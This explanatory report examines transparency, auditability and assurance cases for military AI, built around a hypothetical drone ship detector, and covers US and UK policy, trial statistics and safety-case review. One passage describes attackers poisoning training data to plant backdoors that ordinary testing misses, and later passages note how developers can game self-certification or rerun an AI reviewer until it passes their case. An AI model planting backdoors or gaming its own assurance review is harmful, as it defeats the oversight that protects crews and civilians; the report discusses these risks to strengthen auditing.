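# Transparency and auditability of military AI systems

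## What transparency, auditability and assurance mean for a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence for recruitment, logistics, maintenance, surveillance and targeting. Governments, engineers and arms-control specialists want these systems to be transparent and auditable. A system is transparent to a group of people to the degree that they can see how its makers built and tested it and how its users employ it. It is auditable if it leaves records complete and reliable enough for someone other than the maker to check the maker's claims. People hope these records will provide assurance, which means grounds for sufficient confidence that the system will do its job, within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk.

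A patrol drone might carry a ship detector, which is a model (a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples) that draws boxes around vessels in camera images and gives each a label and a confidence score. The operator has seconds to act on a label, and needs to see what the detector is doing at that moment and know when its labels tend to be wrong, such as in low sun or when fishing boats are packed close together. The commander who sends the drone out needs less detail, but has to know the conditions in which testers have shown the detector to work (its operational design domain) and whether the mission falls within them.

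A government auditor, who arrives months later and may never see the drone fly, wants contracts, test reports, dated model versions and the name of whoever accepted the risk. An ally whose frigate acts on the drone's reports needs some reason to trust a detector that its owner will probably never let the ally inspect. The public needs to know at least that such a system exists, what rules govern it, and that someone independent can find out what happened if the drone mistakes a ferry for a warship.

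Calling a system "transparent" is therefore incomplete without saying to whom. The same detector can be fully transparent to the contractor's engineers and opaque to everyone else in the example.

### How the properties come apart

Assurance rests on evidence. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory, sorts this evidence by source. Process evidence concerns whether the developers followed sound procedures and can show that they did. Product evidence concerns the system itself and comes mostly from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). A test checks one function against a pass mark. An evaluation combines many tests with trial use into an overall judgement. Verification compares the system with its specification, and validation compares it with what the user needs. A ship detector could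 pass verification by finding nearly every vessel over twenty metres, as specified, but fail validation because the smugglers it is meant to catch use eight-metre boats.

Engineers arrange such evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that a stated claim about the system is true, though it does not guarantee the claim. Dstl says teams should also look for evidence against the claim, and that a team that finds none has probably not looked hard enough. The amount of evidence should grow with the likelihood and consequences of failure, and with exposure, meaning how many copies are in use and for how long.

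"Traceability" and "explainability" are often used in place of "transparency". Traceability is the ability to follow a result back through the records to the data, design decisions and people behind it. Explainability is the degree to which a person can find out the reasons for a particular output.

A system can have any of these properties without the others. Suppose the contractor's engineers can open every file of the ship detector, but nobody recorded which version flew in March and someone has since overwritten the test results. The detector is transparent to the engineers, but an auditor could not check any claim about how it performed that month. Suppose instead that the contractor archived every version, kept every test set and logged every flight. The detector is then auditable, because an auditor can rerun the tests and confirm the figures, but it is barely explainable, because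 nobody can say why it labelled a particular grain barge a frigate.

Explanations do not establish that a system is reliable. Software can highlight the pixels that most influenced a label, and an operator may be reassured to see a ship's funnel highlighted even if no one has tested the detector in fog. Good records do not make a detector reliable either, but they can help an auditor discover that it is unreliable, which is valuable.

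*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper for a Canadian think tank, describes a dispute over how much explanation soldiers need. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood holds that explainability serves designers and troubleshooters more than the people who deploy a system. A commander mainly needs to know when the system will work and when it will not, and a fluent explanation may create misplaced trust. An Israeli colonel said similarly in 2023 that he was sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability". Marijan objects that after a possible war crime, investigators must establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person chose badly, which takes some degree of explanation. Both positions seem right, but for different stages of an operation. The operator needs to predict the system's behaviour during the mission, and somebody has to reconstruct it afterwards. With an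 audit trail, a time-ordered record of what the system and its users did, investigators could answer part of their question without knowing how the model works internally.

The available explanations are also weaker than the word "explanation" suggests. One common method is to fit a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to the outputs of the complex model and use the simple model's logic as the explanation. That logic only approximates the complex model's, and Marijan cites critics who call the result an "ersatz understanding".

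### The official wording

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable (*DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, 2020). Under the traceable principle, the department is to develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", how developers made it and how it operates. This includes "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources and design procedures and documentation".

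In its 2019 proposal, the *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, the Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel that drafted the principles, said "technical experts" had to understand the system. The final wording changed this to "relevant personnel", which can include commanders, operators and lawyers. It is also vaguer, since the department decides who is relevant.

The Defense Innovation Board described the records more concretely. During development, the makers would hand over design documents, data sources and datasheets. The datasheets would state who or what the data cover, when and how they were collected, how they were cleaned and labelled, and which uses they suit. Together, these documents record provenance, the origin and handling of data or a model. After deployment, the department could automatically test a system with hypothetical cases to catch bias or brittleness, hold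 after-action reviews, and log who used the system and for what purpose. The Board noted that after-action reviews need stored data, but small machines at the front have little weight or power to spare for storage. The patrol drone has this constraint.

The Department of Defense later set a stricter requirement for weapons. Its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can explain as well as audit. Scharre (2023), who annotated the directive for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that this language was new and linked it to the opacity of deep learning. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, but the 2020 principles still apply to the patrol drone's ship detector if the drone carries no weapon.

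Other governments took up the 2020 wording in November 2023, when they and the United States issued the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of political commitments rather than a treaty. Under measure F, states should ensure that the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation of their military AI are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel".

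The words "their" and "defense" limit the audience to each state's own defence staff. In this clause, the endorsing governments promise nothing to the public or to allies, including one another. A parliamentary audit office would not obviously qualify, and would have to rely on domestic law for access. Elsewhere in the *Political Declaration*, the governments undertake to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation of these measures". This is the closest they come to a public commitment, but it is weak because it concerns how a state carries out the measures in general, and each state decides what is appropriate.

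The standing of the original principle has become less certain in the United States. The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued in January, does not mention the 2020 principles. In it, the secretary redefined "Responsible AI" around models free of ideological tuning and of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, and ordered the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line. The principles have not lapsed, however. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, still describes Responsible AI as the department's way of putting them into practice.

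### Why a learned model is harder to audit than ordinary software

An auditor of conventional software can trace a requirement through increasingly detailed steps. For example, if a drone must turn for home when its battery falls below 30 per cent, the design documents contain that rule, some lines of code carry it out, and a test shows that they do. The auditor reports any gap between these steps as a finding.

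No line of code in a learned ship detector defines a ship. Dstl explains that much of what the customer wants from a learned model is specified only in the training data, and imprecisely. Thousands of labelled pictures together express something like "boxes go around things like these". Other requirements are specified in the loss function, the formula that scores errors during training and so determines which errors the finished model will tend to avoid. If missing a warship is much worse than flagging a rock, the loss function has to reflect that. An auditor who wants to know what the makers were aiming for must therefore examine the images, labels and loss function, which are only indirectly linked to the model's behaviour.

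Testing only partly fills the gap. A good score on a test set gives confidence about data like that set. A test set can be large and evenly spread in a mathematical sense and still contain hardly any night scenes, so Dstl also asks for coverage that is meaningful in context. Tests are also laborious, because there is no simple rule for the correct answer, which makes it hard to run many of them automatically. When a test fails, the engineers have no faulty line of code to correct. They can change the data or the training and try again, but it is hard to know in advance which change will help.

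An auditor's findings about one version of a system may be of little use to a commander who is using an updated version a few months later. Under Dstl's rule, any change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware calls for retesting. Hardware is included because a drone's processor may store numbers less precisely than the machines that trained the model, and that alone can alter outputs. This rule is awkward for a military that wants new models fast. The Department of War has told its AI office to arrange deliveries so that units can have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. In the same memorandum, the secretary listed test and evaluation and certification among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate.

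Test evidence can stop applying even if nobody changes the model. Marijan gives the example of a reconnaissance system tested thoroughly in Ukraine and then sent to a desert. The software is the same and the test reports are still accurate for Ukraine, but they don't cover desert conditions. She favours a new approval process whenever a system leaves the setting in which its users tested it.

### What secrecy adds

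Civilian models raise most of these difficulties too. The military case differs in how few people may look.

A navy will usually classify training data such as pictures of ships from a naval drone, because they reveal what the drone's cameras can resolve and where it has been flying. Sharing only the finished model may still expose the data, because an attacker can sometimes recover training data from a deployed algorithm. Dstl warns that this may take surprisingly few runs.

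Adversaries also gain from knowing a system's weaknesses. The list of conditions in which the ship detector fails is the most useful page in an auditor's file, and it would be just as useful to an enemy captain. Disclosing details of the data supply carries a similar risk. By altering a small amount of training data, an attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that changes the model's behaviour only in particular circumstances and that ordinary testing may therefore miss. Marijan accepts that too much openness could show hostile parties where to poison data. Yet backdoors are also a reason to have someone other than the developers examine the system, since developers who missed a backdoor once may well miss it again.

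Dstl recommends that an independent team test the most critical algorithms with independent data, but independent testers are scarce. Classification limits the candidates to people with clearances, many of whom work for the ministry buying the system or the company selling it. Academics who might probe a commercial image model for free cannot access a military one. A ministry could fall back on the vendor's own certificate, but Marijan notes that developers can game self-certification.

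These reasons are stronger for some documents than for others. Publishing the detector's failure cases would directly help an enemy, but it is much harder to see what an enemy would gain from learning that the navy retests after every update or that the testers do not report to the programme manager.

### Marijan's case for wider transparency

Marijan distinguishes internal transparency, which concerns what a military's own operators and staff can know about a system, from external transparency, which concerns what other states and the public can know. Governments readily commit to internal transparency, but she thinks it is not enough. Suspicion about what a rival is building can itself feed an arms race, and a country's assurances about its own conduct persuade few people who cannot see evidence for them. She gives the example of Israel, whose statement that its AI systems do not select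 targets without human involvement did not satisfy people alarmed by reports about those systems.

Her evidence that more is possible comes from older weapons. States disclose arms transfers, though inconsistently. Some nuclear powers have exchanged or published the number of their delivery systems and the approximate number of their warheads as a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers mistrust without requiring anyone to disarm. Powerful states have often had selfish reasons to take part, such as drawing less open countries into exchanging information. For military AI, she proposes that states exchange policies and some technical information, giving priority to the riskiest uses. She calls the aim "translucency", a partial view of the applications that matter most to global security. She also wants legally binding rules on the use of force and regards transparency as a supplement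 to them.

The nuclear precedent is an imperfect fit. Other states can check a declared number of missile launchers against satellite pictures, and the number doesn't reveal how the missiles work. The equivalent figure for the ship detector is the number of drones that carry it, which wouldn't help anyone worried about ferries. Outsiders want to know how the navy tested the detector and how much control humans have over its use. Marijan draws on a 2015 suggestion from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that comes closer to providing this information. The institute suggested that states exchange their standards and procedures for deploying weapons, and describe the degree and type of human control in particular systems. A government could do much of this without revealing any failure cases.

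Other governments would then have a description but no records to check it against. In the terms above, the system would be somewhat more transparent to them but no more auditable. Marijan herself thinks evaluation or certification by outside institutions is out of reach in the near term. She also doubts that states will tell one another how they recertify systems for new conditions, which is in tension with her hope that they will exchange information about testing.

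## The Pentagon's claims-based assurance framework

An outsider can check a claim about a military AI system only if someone inside has written the claim down and attached evidence to it. Kapusta, Jin and five colleagues (2025) proposed a procedure for doing this in American defence programmes in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Five of the seven worked in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), one at MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, and one at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Their framework adapts a more general process from *AI Assurance*, by Robbins, Eris and colleagues at MITRE, to the approvals a military system needs before fielding.

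Kapusta and colleagues object that, in existing practice, each office checks only its own part. A penetration-testing team looks for familiar software holes and may never test the model on slightly altered images. A safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without asking whether a printed patch on a wall could make it swerve, so the robot can pass both reviews and still be dangerous. The offices also use different words for risk, and each wants its own report, so developers rerun tests and write up much the same results several times. Kapusta and colleagues want a single argument that draws on all of this work, partly because they think it would be faster.

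### One claim and three phases

The top-level claim for every system is that, within its defined scope, it will do its job "without introducing unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle". The programme has to define these terms for its own system. If the scope of the ship detector is ice-free coastal water, the claim doesn't cover labels it produces in an ice field. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, as in the Pentagon's existing safety standard, but harm here includes damage to the mission as well as to people and equipment. No system is free of risk, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable by weighing it against operational need, policy and how much risk the service will tolerate.

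In the *prepare* phase, the developers describe the mission need, the system, its users and its foreseeable misuses. They document the models and data, how humans will interact with them, and who will be accountable. Then they split the top-level claim into sub-claims, and decide what types of evidence would support each one and how reviewers will accept or reject the result. Ideally they do this early in development, since a team that sets its pass mark after seeing the results will usually choose one that the system meets. The developers record these decisions in an assurance plan, which also covers roles, schedule, resources and the rules for looking after the system once it is in service.

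In the *establish* phase, the team repeatedly plans an assessment, carries it out, analyses the results, fixes what it can, and checks that each fix is in place and has worked. An assessment can be a test, survey, audit, inspection or simulation. Early rounds look for hazards, and later ones try the system in realistic conditions. Reviewers then examine the assurance case under the rules in the plan, and the people named in the plan either accept it or send it back to the team for another round. Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" only once the relevant stakeholders have accepted the case for the top-level claim.

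That acceptance is provisional. In the *maintain* phase, the programme watches for anomalies and for drift, a gradual change in what the cameras see compared with the training data. It also collects feedback from crews, tracks which version each drone carries, and tells those affected about changes. The programme must reassess the system at regular intervals, after any major change, and whenever someone identifies a risk the programme may not have anticipated. Retraining the model is a modification, so it must go through the programme's change procedure. Staff must also investigate mishaps, and their findings can send the system back to an earlier phase. If crews use the detector outside its scope, its assurance no longer holds, even if nothing has gone wrong.

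The framework is much more prescriptive about the steps of assurance than about the standard a system must meet. Kapusta and colleagues set no minimum performance or maximum risk. They do not say who should review a case, or that reviewers must be independent of the developers, and the developers themselves draw up the criteria by which stakeholders express their confidence. A programme could therefore follow every step with a low pass mark and sympathetic reviewers, and still call its system "assured". The framework does little to prevent such a lenient decision, but makes it easier to discover, because an auditor would find a record of the pass mark and of the people who agreed to it.

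### Whether the Pentagon has adopted it

Unlike the British directive on dependable AI in defence, the framework is only a proposal. Kapusta and colleagues themselves say that programmes would need more detail on its steps, and on how those steps fit existing policy, before applying it. The Pentagon does not appear to have adopted it. In August 2026, the web page for CDAO's *AI Assurance* initiative showed only "Coming Soon" under its heading.

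Work on assurance cases in general is further along. Johnson (2025), in *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, described an online toolkit that helps teams document an assurance case and a portal where they can share tools and paperwork for reuse. Johnson, the department's chief of responsible AI, also listed gaps in the assurance workforce and immature testing methods among the office's constraints.

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) explains that a 2024 Pentagon manual also makes assurance cases part of testing. The manual requires the government to test a model with data independent of the contractor's training data. But each service decides how large a sample is enough, which statistical methods are valid and which attacks testers must try. Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, imagines that the Air Force has certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and that the Navy wants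 to adapt it for ship turbines. The Navy's testers would start from scratch, with no obligation even to read the Air Force's case. If two services in the same department can't rely on each other's cases, an ally has little reason to expect that it could.

Congress has ordered a department-wide assessment framework that could succeed the claims-based one. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, requires a team led by the head of CDAO to complete the framework by 1 June 2027. The department must use it to assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. The new framework must include performance standards, which Kapusta and colleagues left out. However, a system is "major" only if, among other conditions, at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A ship detector used by forty drone crews might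 not qualify, even if its mistakes were serious.

Courtney notes that the January 2026 AI strategy created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive requirements that are not in statute. The board could presumably exempt a programme from the framework of Kapusta and colleagues if CDAO adopted it on its own authority, but not if a statute required it.

The Pentagon has renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in November that the leadership page of the office's website now lists only two positions. This leaves outsiders with less information about who is accountable for a system. The department says that existing programmes will continue.

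### A small case for the ship detector

Kapusta and colleagues left templates and examples to future work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments, the rules that connect evidence to claims.

A navy might claim that the ship detector will help crews find and identify vessels without an unacceptable risk that anyone treats a civilian ship as a warship. The claim would cover use by day and night, in coastal waters and in waves of up to two metres. The case for it might have five sub-claims.

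| Sub-claim | Evidence | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 95% of vessels longer than eight metres. | Tests on images from flights that the developers kept out of training, rerun on the drone's own processor | Low wooden boats in choppy water |
| It labels a civilian vessel as a warship in fewer than 1% of encounters. | 300 encounters with civilian vessels and no such error | Few encounters in any one kind of weather |
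| Operators overrule most wrong labels before anyone acts on them. | Simulator sessions with planted errors | Tired operators at the end of a long patrol |
| An opponent cannot easily fool the detector. | Sea trials against a team with decoys and paint, and a check on where the training data came from | Disguises that the team did not think of |
| Every drone carries the approved version, and crews report errors. | Version logs and a practice incident | Delays while a drone is out of contact |

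These rows draw on the four kinds of testing in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024): the model alone, the model inside the larger system, the system with its human users, and realistic missions against a realistic adversary. Someone with the authority to accept the risks in the right-hand column would have to do so, ideally in writing.

The case also needs an argument for why the five sub-claims together support the main one. Roughly, the argument here is that a ferry can be harmed only if the detector mislabels it and the operator believes the label. The detector seldom makes this mistake, and operators usually notice when it does. The sub-claims about opponents and versions give reasons to think these results still hold for the drone on patrol.

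If the detector mislabels one civilian vessel in a hundred and operators catch nine mistakes in ten, one civilian vessel in a thousand gets through mislabeled, provided that operators catch the detector's real mistakes as often as the planted ones. They may not, because fog that confuses the detector also confuses people. The testers could not check this because the detector made no such mistakes in its 300 encounters, so they had to invent the ones they showed operators.

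### What 300 clean trials can show

Three hundred encounters without a critical error sounds like a lot, but it supports a fairly modest claim. Let *p* be the true rate at which the detector labels civilian vessels as warships, and suppose the encounters are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *n* of them without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher the true error rate, the luckier the testers would have to be to see a clean run. By convention, they rule out any rate so high that a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

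*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 error-free trials it is 0.99%, so the navy's sub-claim only just holds. The true rate may be far lower, but these trials can't establish that. One error in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and the sub-claim would fail.

Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how often the drone meets civilian vessels. If it passes fifty on each patrol, it will mislabel one as a warship once every two patrols, on average. At 0.1%, it would do so once every twenty patrols. To show that the error rate is no higher than 0.1%, the testers need about 3,000 trials without an error.

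The figures get worse when the testers separate the conditions. Three levels of visibility, two sea states, and day or night make twelve combinations. 300 trials spread evenly give 25 for each combination, with an upper bound of about 11%. To be 95% confident in all twelve bounds at once, the testers have to loosen them to about 20%.

Suppose the detector mislabels one ferry in twenty on foggy nights in choppy water and makes no other errors. It would have a 28% chance of passing all 25 of its trials in that condition. Its average error rate over the twelve conditions would be about 0.4%, so the claim of less than 1% would be true but would badly mislead a crew flying over choppy water on a foggy night. Showing an error rate below 1% in every condition takes about 3,600 error-free trials in total, and showing 0.1% takes about 36,000. Testers need fewer if they can justify treating some conditions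 as equivalent, such as calm and choppy water. That justification becomes part of the assurance case, where reviewers can challenge it.

The formula also depends on what counts as one trial. If the 300 trials are ten video frames of each of 30 ships, and the detector tends to get all ten frames of a ship right or all ten wrong, then *n* is closer to 30 and the bound is nearly 10%. The trials must resemble the patrols too. An enemy who disguises a missile boat as a ferry is deliberately choosing a case that the testers did not try, and tests on ordinary ferries, however many, give little evidence of how the detector would handle it.

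Any change to the model calls for retesting, so a navy that installs a new version every month has to repeat the trials every month or explain why the old results still apply. Simulation can make the trials less expensive to repeat, but someone then has to show that the simulated sea is enough like the real one. Each American service sets its own sample sizes, so a system reported to have passed its tests without a critical error could have undergone 25 trials or 3,000. An auditor should ask how many trials were run in total and under each condition.

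### How reviewers attack a case

Real cases are much longer than five rows. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 supporting documents. The paper also describes a standard four-stage review method from 2007. Reviewers identify the argument, check that its form is correct, assess whether it is spelled out fully enough to judge, and finally try to defeat it.

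That last stage matters most, but tired reviewers may barely reach it. According to Yu and colleagues, having to find the argument in a huge file can lead to superficial rounds of review that mostly concern presentation. Reviewers also tend to know the system less well than its developers, who often assume knowledge that the reviewers don't have.

Engineers call an objection that weakens or breaks a case a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a video in which the ship detector labels a car ferry as a frigate. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the discovery that all 300 encounters took place in summer, or that the same ferries appear in the training images. The claim could still be true, but the trials no longer give much reason to believe it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives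 an example from small drones. The claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind holds unless there is unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

Developers are badly placed to find such objections because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A team writing an assurance case starts by assuming its system is acceptable, then collects support for that conclusion. It accepts good test results without question but looks for faults in the test when the results are bad. Dstl's advice to look for evidence against the claim is meant to counter this, but a team can follow it half-heartedly, listing a dozen weak objections and answering them all to look rigorous. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor records of defeaters leave room to game an audit in this way, and that unaddressed defeaters lead to overconfidence.

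Gohar and colleagues propose recording each objection, or defeater, on a standard card. The card has sixteen fields, drawn from 46 papers. They include how someone found the objection, in which version of the system, how serious it is, what the team did about it, what risk remains and what should reopen the question. A card for the ship detector might say that a tester noticed in May that every ferry in the trials was white, that the team then ran 40 trials with dark-hulled ferries, and that it should look again if the drone moves to another region. The team also keeps the objections it rejected, with its reasons, and these may be the most useful records for an auditor who wants to know how hard the team looked. So far Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards only in two case studies of their own, so it is unclear how well other teams would use them.

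A card still has to go to a reviewer who is willing to reject the case. Lee and colleagues separate the roles more clearly than Kapusta and colleagues do: developers build the case, a government body or accredited third party validates it, and a registry keeps the validated versions so that overseers can trace changes.

Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could do some of the reviewing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, built prompts from the rules, and had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models found and described some real problems, but they also invented things and wrote comments too generic to help a developer. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still needed. All four models are now old, and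 current ones may well do better. The experiment scored the written reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A defence ministry would also want to know what share of serious flaws a model catches, which it could measure by planting flaws in a sound case.

Language models seem best suited to tedious checks, such as reading 500 pages to confirm that every claim has evidence and that the version numbers agree. Undercutting defeaters are harder to find because they often depend on a fact missing from the file, such as the season in which the drone flew. Developers who can run the reviewing model on their own drafts also have an incentive to keep rewriting until it finds no problems, which makes a clean review weak evidence that the claims are sound. Classification is less of an obstacle than one might expect, at least in the United States, where the Pentagon's GenAI.mil project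 aims to provide AI tools at every classification level.

### Whether the case needs explanations

The five sub-claims for the ship detector do not include a claim that anyone can explain its labels. Kapusta and colleagues might not object, since they treat explainability as one method of controlling some risks. They write that a user who can see the reason for an output may be able to avoid a mishap, and that a lack of explanations makes failures harder to diagnose.

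Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations help engineers more than users in the field. If a machine operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. Reading them beforehand hardly helps, since nobody knows exactly what the machine will encounter, and a list of everything that might affect its decisions would be too long to use. If a human is supervising, they have little time to read. A brief explanation leaves out the subtle factors behind a decision, and a full one takes too long and may require an engineer's training to understand.

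Explanations can also mislead. Wood cites software that highlighted the parts of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for "Siberian husky", and then the parts that counted as evidence for "transverse flute". The two highlighted images looked almost the same. An operator who saw only the first would probably have found it convincing.

Wood also worries that explanations will make commanders careless about training. If a system explains its actions, commanders may think that anyone with general training can operate it, or can switch to it from a similar system. Wood thinks safe use depends much more on long practice with the particular machine, and compares this to soldiers' work with animals. A dog handler can predict what the dog will do without knowing its reasoning. Wood assumes that the armed forces are trying to act in good faith, which is reasonable in a philosophical argument,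 but an auditor cannot take it for granted.

Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who both work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, argue in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that defence organisations need a clear understanding of how their AI systems work. One of their examples, from research on mission planning, is a mathematical method for improving a system by trial and error. The method often assumes that small changes in the inputs lead to small changes in the outcome, which can be false in war, where losing one bridge may ruin an entire plan. A modest set of trials could easily miss this problem, while an engineer who can read the design has a good chance of spotting it. Companies often keep such details secret to protect their competitive advantage, so Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest contracts that keep a system closed to the market but let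 trusted government partners audit it.

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Wood mostly discusses explanations of single outputs for people in the middle of an operation. Lindelauf and Meerveld mostly want the institution to have access to the design, and nothing in Wood's argument counts against that. How much explanation the commander needs remains in dispute. Lindelauf and Meerveld leave open what level and type of explanation an end-user or commander can understand in a given operational and legal context.

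The two views call for different evidence. On Wood's view, the case should show that the crew can predict the detector's behaviour. Testers could show crews new scenes, ask whether the detector will get each one right, and only then reveal its labels. They would have to test each condition separately, with the crews and the detector version that will deploy, so this would again require large numbers of trials. On Lindelauf and Meerveld's view, the case should include the design documents, the training data and the model's main assumptions, along with a contract that lets government staff inspect them. The government also needs staff who can understand this material. Inspection could save some testing, because an engineer who knows what the detector relies on can choose the conditions most likely to make it fail.

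If the navy wants to count explanations on the operator's screen as a safety measure, it also needs evidence that they improve safety. A test could have operators judge the same sightings with and without the highlighted pixels, with some sightings labeled correctly and others incorrectly. The highlights help if operators overrule more of the wrong labels without also rejecting more of the right ones or taking too long. If the highlights only make operators feel more confident, they may be reducing safety.

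Lindelauf and Meerveld also point out that explanations of object detectors often get worse when the data change, for instance when the system moves to a new setting. Testers tend to have the fewest trials in those conditions, so that is where programme staff would be most tempted to offer explanations instead. A reviewer who sees 50 trials in night fog and a highlighted picture of a funnel should ask how well the highlighting works in night fog.

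## The United Kingdom's directive on dependable AI in defence

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) binds British defence staff, whereas American programmes are free to ignore the framework of Kapusta and colleagues. The directive is Part 1 of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) and applies to everyone in the ministry who researches, buys, tests or uses AI, from the first idea for a system until its disposal. It is internal policy rather than an act of Parliament. According to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), the ministry had already issued it internally by that spring, and the public version, 1.1, dates from November.

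The ministry had published five ethical principles in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. A principle such as "understanding" is hard to audit on its own, but the directive requires each project team to list the groups of people who deal with its system and work out how much each group needs to know. An auditor can ask to see that list. The directive similarly translates responsibility into a list of named people and reliability into performance targets with test results.

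Whether an auditor can report a breach depends on whether the directive uses "must" or "should". "Must" marks a compulsory action, while "should" marks good practice that staff ought to consider and apply as far as they can. A team that cannot comply with a "must" may depart from it if it assesses and manages the extra risk. In the cover note, the Ministry of Defence calls the directive in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. The Ministry tells organisations that fall short to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. An auditor who finds a test missing should therefore also find a risk assessment and a plan, without which the team cannot justify the omission.

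### One project under the directive

Suppose the Royal Navy wants the ship detector for its patrol drones. The directive covers it, since object detection for surveillance is the first example on the Ministry of Defence's list of what is in scope. (Office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot are out of scope when the material they produce carries little risk.)

The team must begin with an ethical risk assessment and repeat it whenever the project changes enough to alter the risk. The assessment gives one of five ratings. The navy itself can approve a project rated minor or moderate. A project rated major goes to a ministry-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Projects rated severe or critical go to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. For any project rated major or above, the team should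 also record why it chose AI over existing technology.

The rating reflects residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". This is sensible, but it gives a team some influence over who judges its work. In the assurance case for the ship detector, operators caught nine in ten wrong labels. If the team relies on that figure, the rating might fall from major to moderate, and the navy would then be approving its own project. But the figure came only from planted errors, so the approver's seniority could depend on the least certain number in the file. An auditor should ask what the rating would be if operators caught only half of the wrong labels.

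The Ministry of Defence also gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", roughly the use of physical force. It is unclear whether this includes an unarmed drone when a frigate might fire based on its reports.

Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who must ensure that all its AI projects have appropriate assurance. Project leaders must tell this officer about any "medium or high risk" system. These terms do not match the five ratings, so a team with a moderate project has to guess whether to report it, and reporting is the safer choice. If a research laboratory develops the detector and hands it to the navy, the laboratory's officer must check that the navy has proper lines of accountability, and the navy's officer must understand and accept the risk. After an accident, investigators would have a named person on each side of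 the handover.

The directive is weaker on independence. It says that large or ethically risky projects should have an ethics manager and an independent ethics assurance mechanism, but it does not require either. The ethics manager can hold another job on the project, such as safety manager, if they are competent and independent enough.

#### Data

The team must keep three separate sets of data. Developers train the model on the training data and use the test data to judge when they have trained it enough. A separate team then checks the result with the verification data. This last set is necessary because the developers use the test results to make choices about the model. If they try forty versions of the detector and keep the one that scores best on the test pictures, they have partly selected for luck on those pictures, and the score will overstate how well the model performs.

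Three data sets can still share the same gap. If all the images come from the same summer's flights, the verification team will not discover that the detector fails in winter. The Ministry of Defence therefore recommends, but does not require, collecting verification data separately where possible. It also recommends that teams balance the data according to what the model needs. Warships are much rarer at sea than fishing boats, so the training set might need a higher proportion of them than a drone would encounter.

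A compulsory rule requires the team to assure and record the data's provenance from collection until the AI takes it in. For a picture of a ferry, the record might include the drone, the camera, the date, the person who drew the box around it and any later editing. Staff must also control versions of the data as carefully as versions of the model. An auditor could use these records to check whether the same ferries appear in both the training and the verification pictures.

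#### Tests, updates and monitoring

Testers must try the detector throughout its operational design domain, including at its limits, and show that it behaves safely outside that domain. If the domain ends at waves of two metres, they must test it at two metres and at three. In three-metre waves, the detector could satisfy the rule by withholding its labels and warning the operator, without having to recognise ships.

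The Ministry of Defence sets no pass mark, but the team must define performance targets and show, with confidence that matches the risk of failure, that the system meets them. The team should also provide evidence that it tested enough, such as how much of the domain the tests covered. Unfortunately, this evidence is only recommended, and without the coverage figures a reviewer may not notice that a good average includes hardly any trials in night fog.

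Where AI replaces people or older equipment, the team may instead be able to argue that the new system is "globally at least equivalent". The navy could compare the detector with human lookouts, which is fair if someone has measured how often lookouts are wrong. An overall comparison could again hide poor results in foggy weather.

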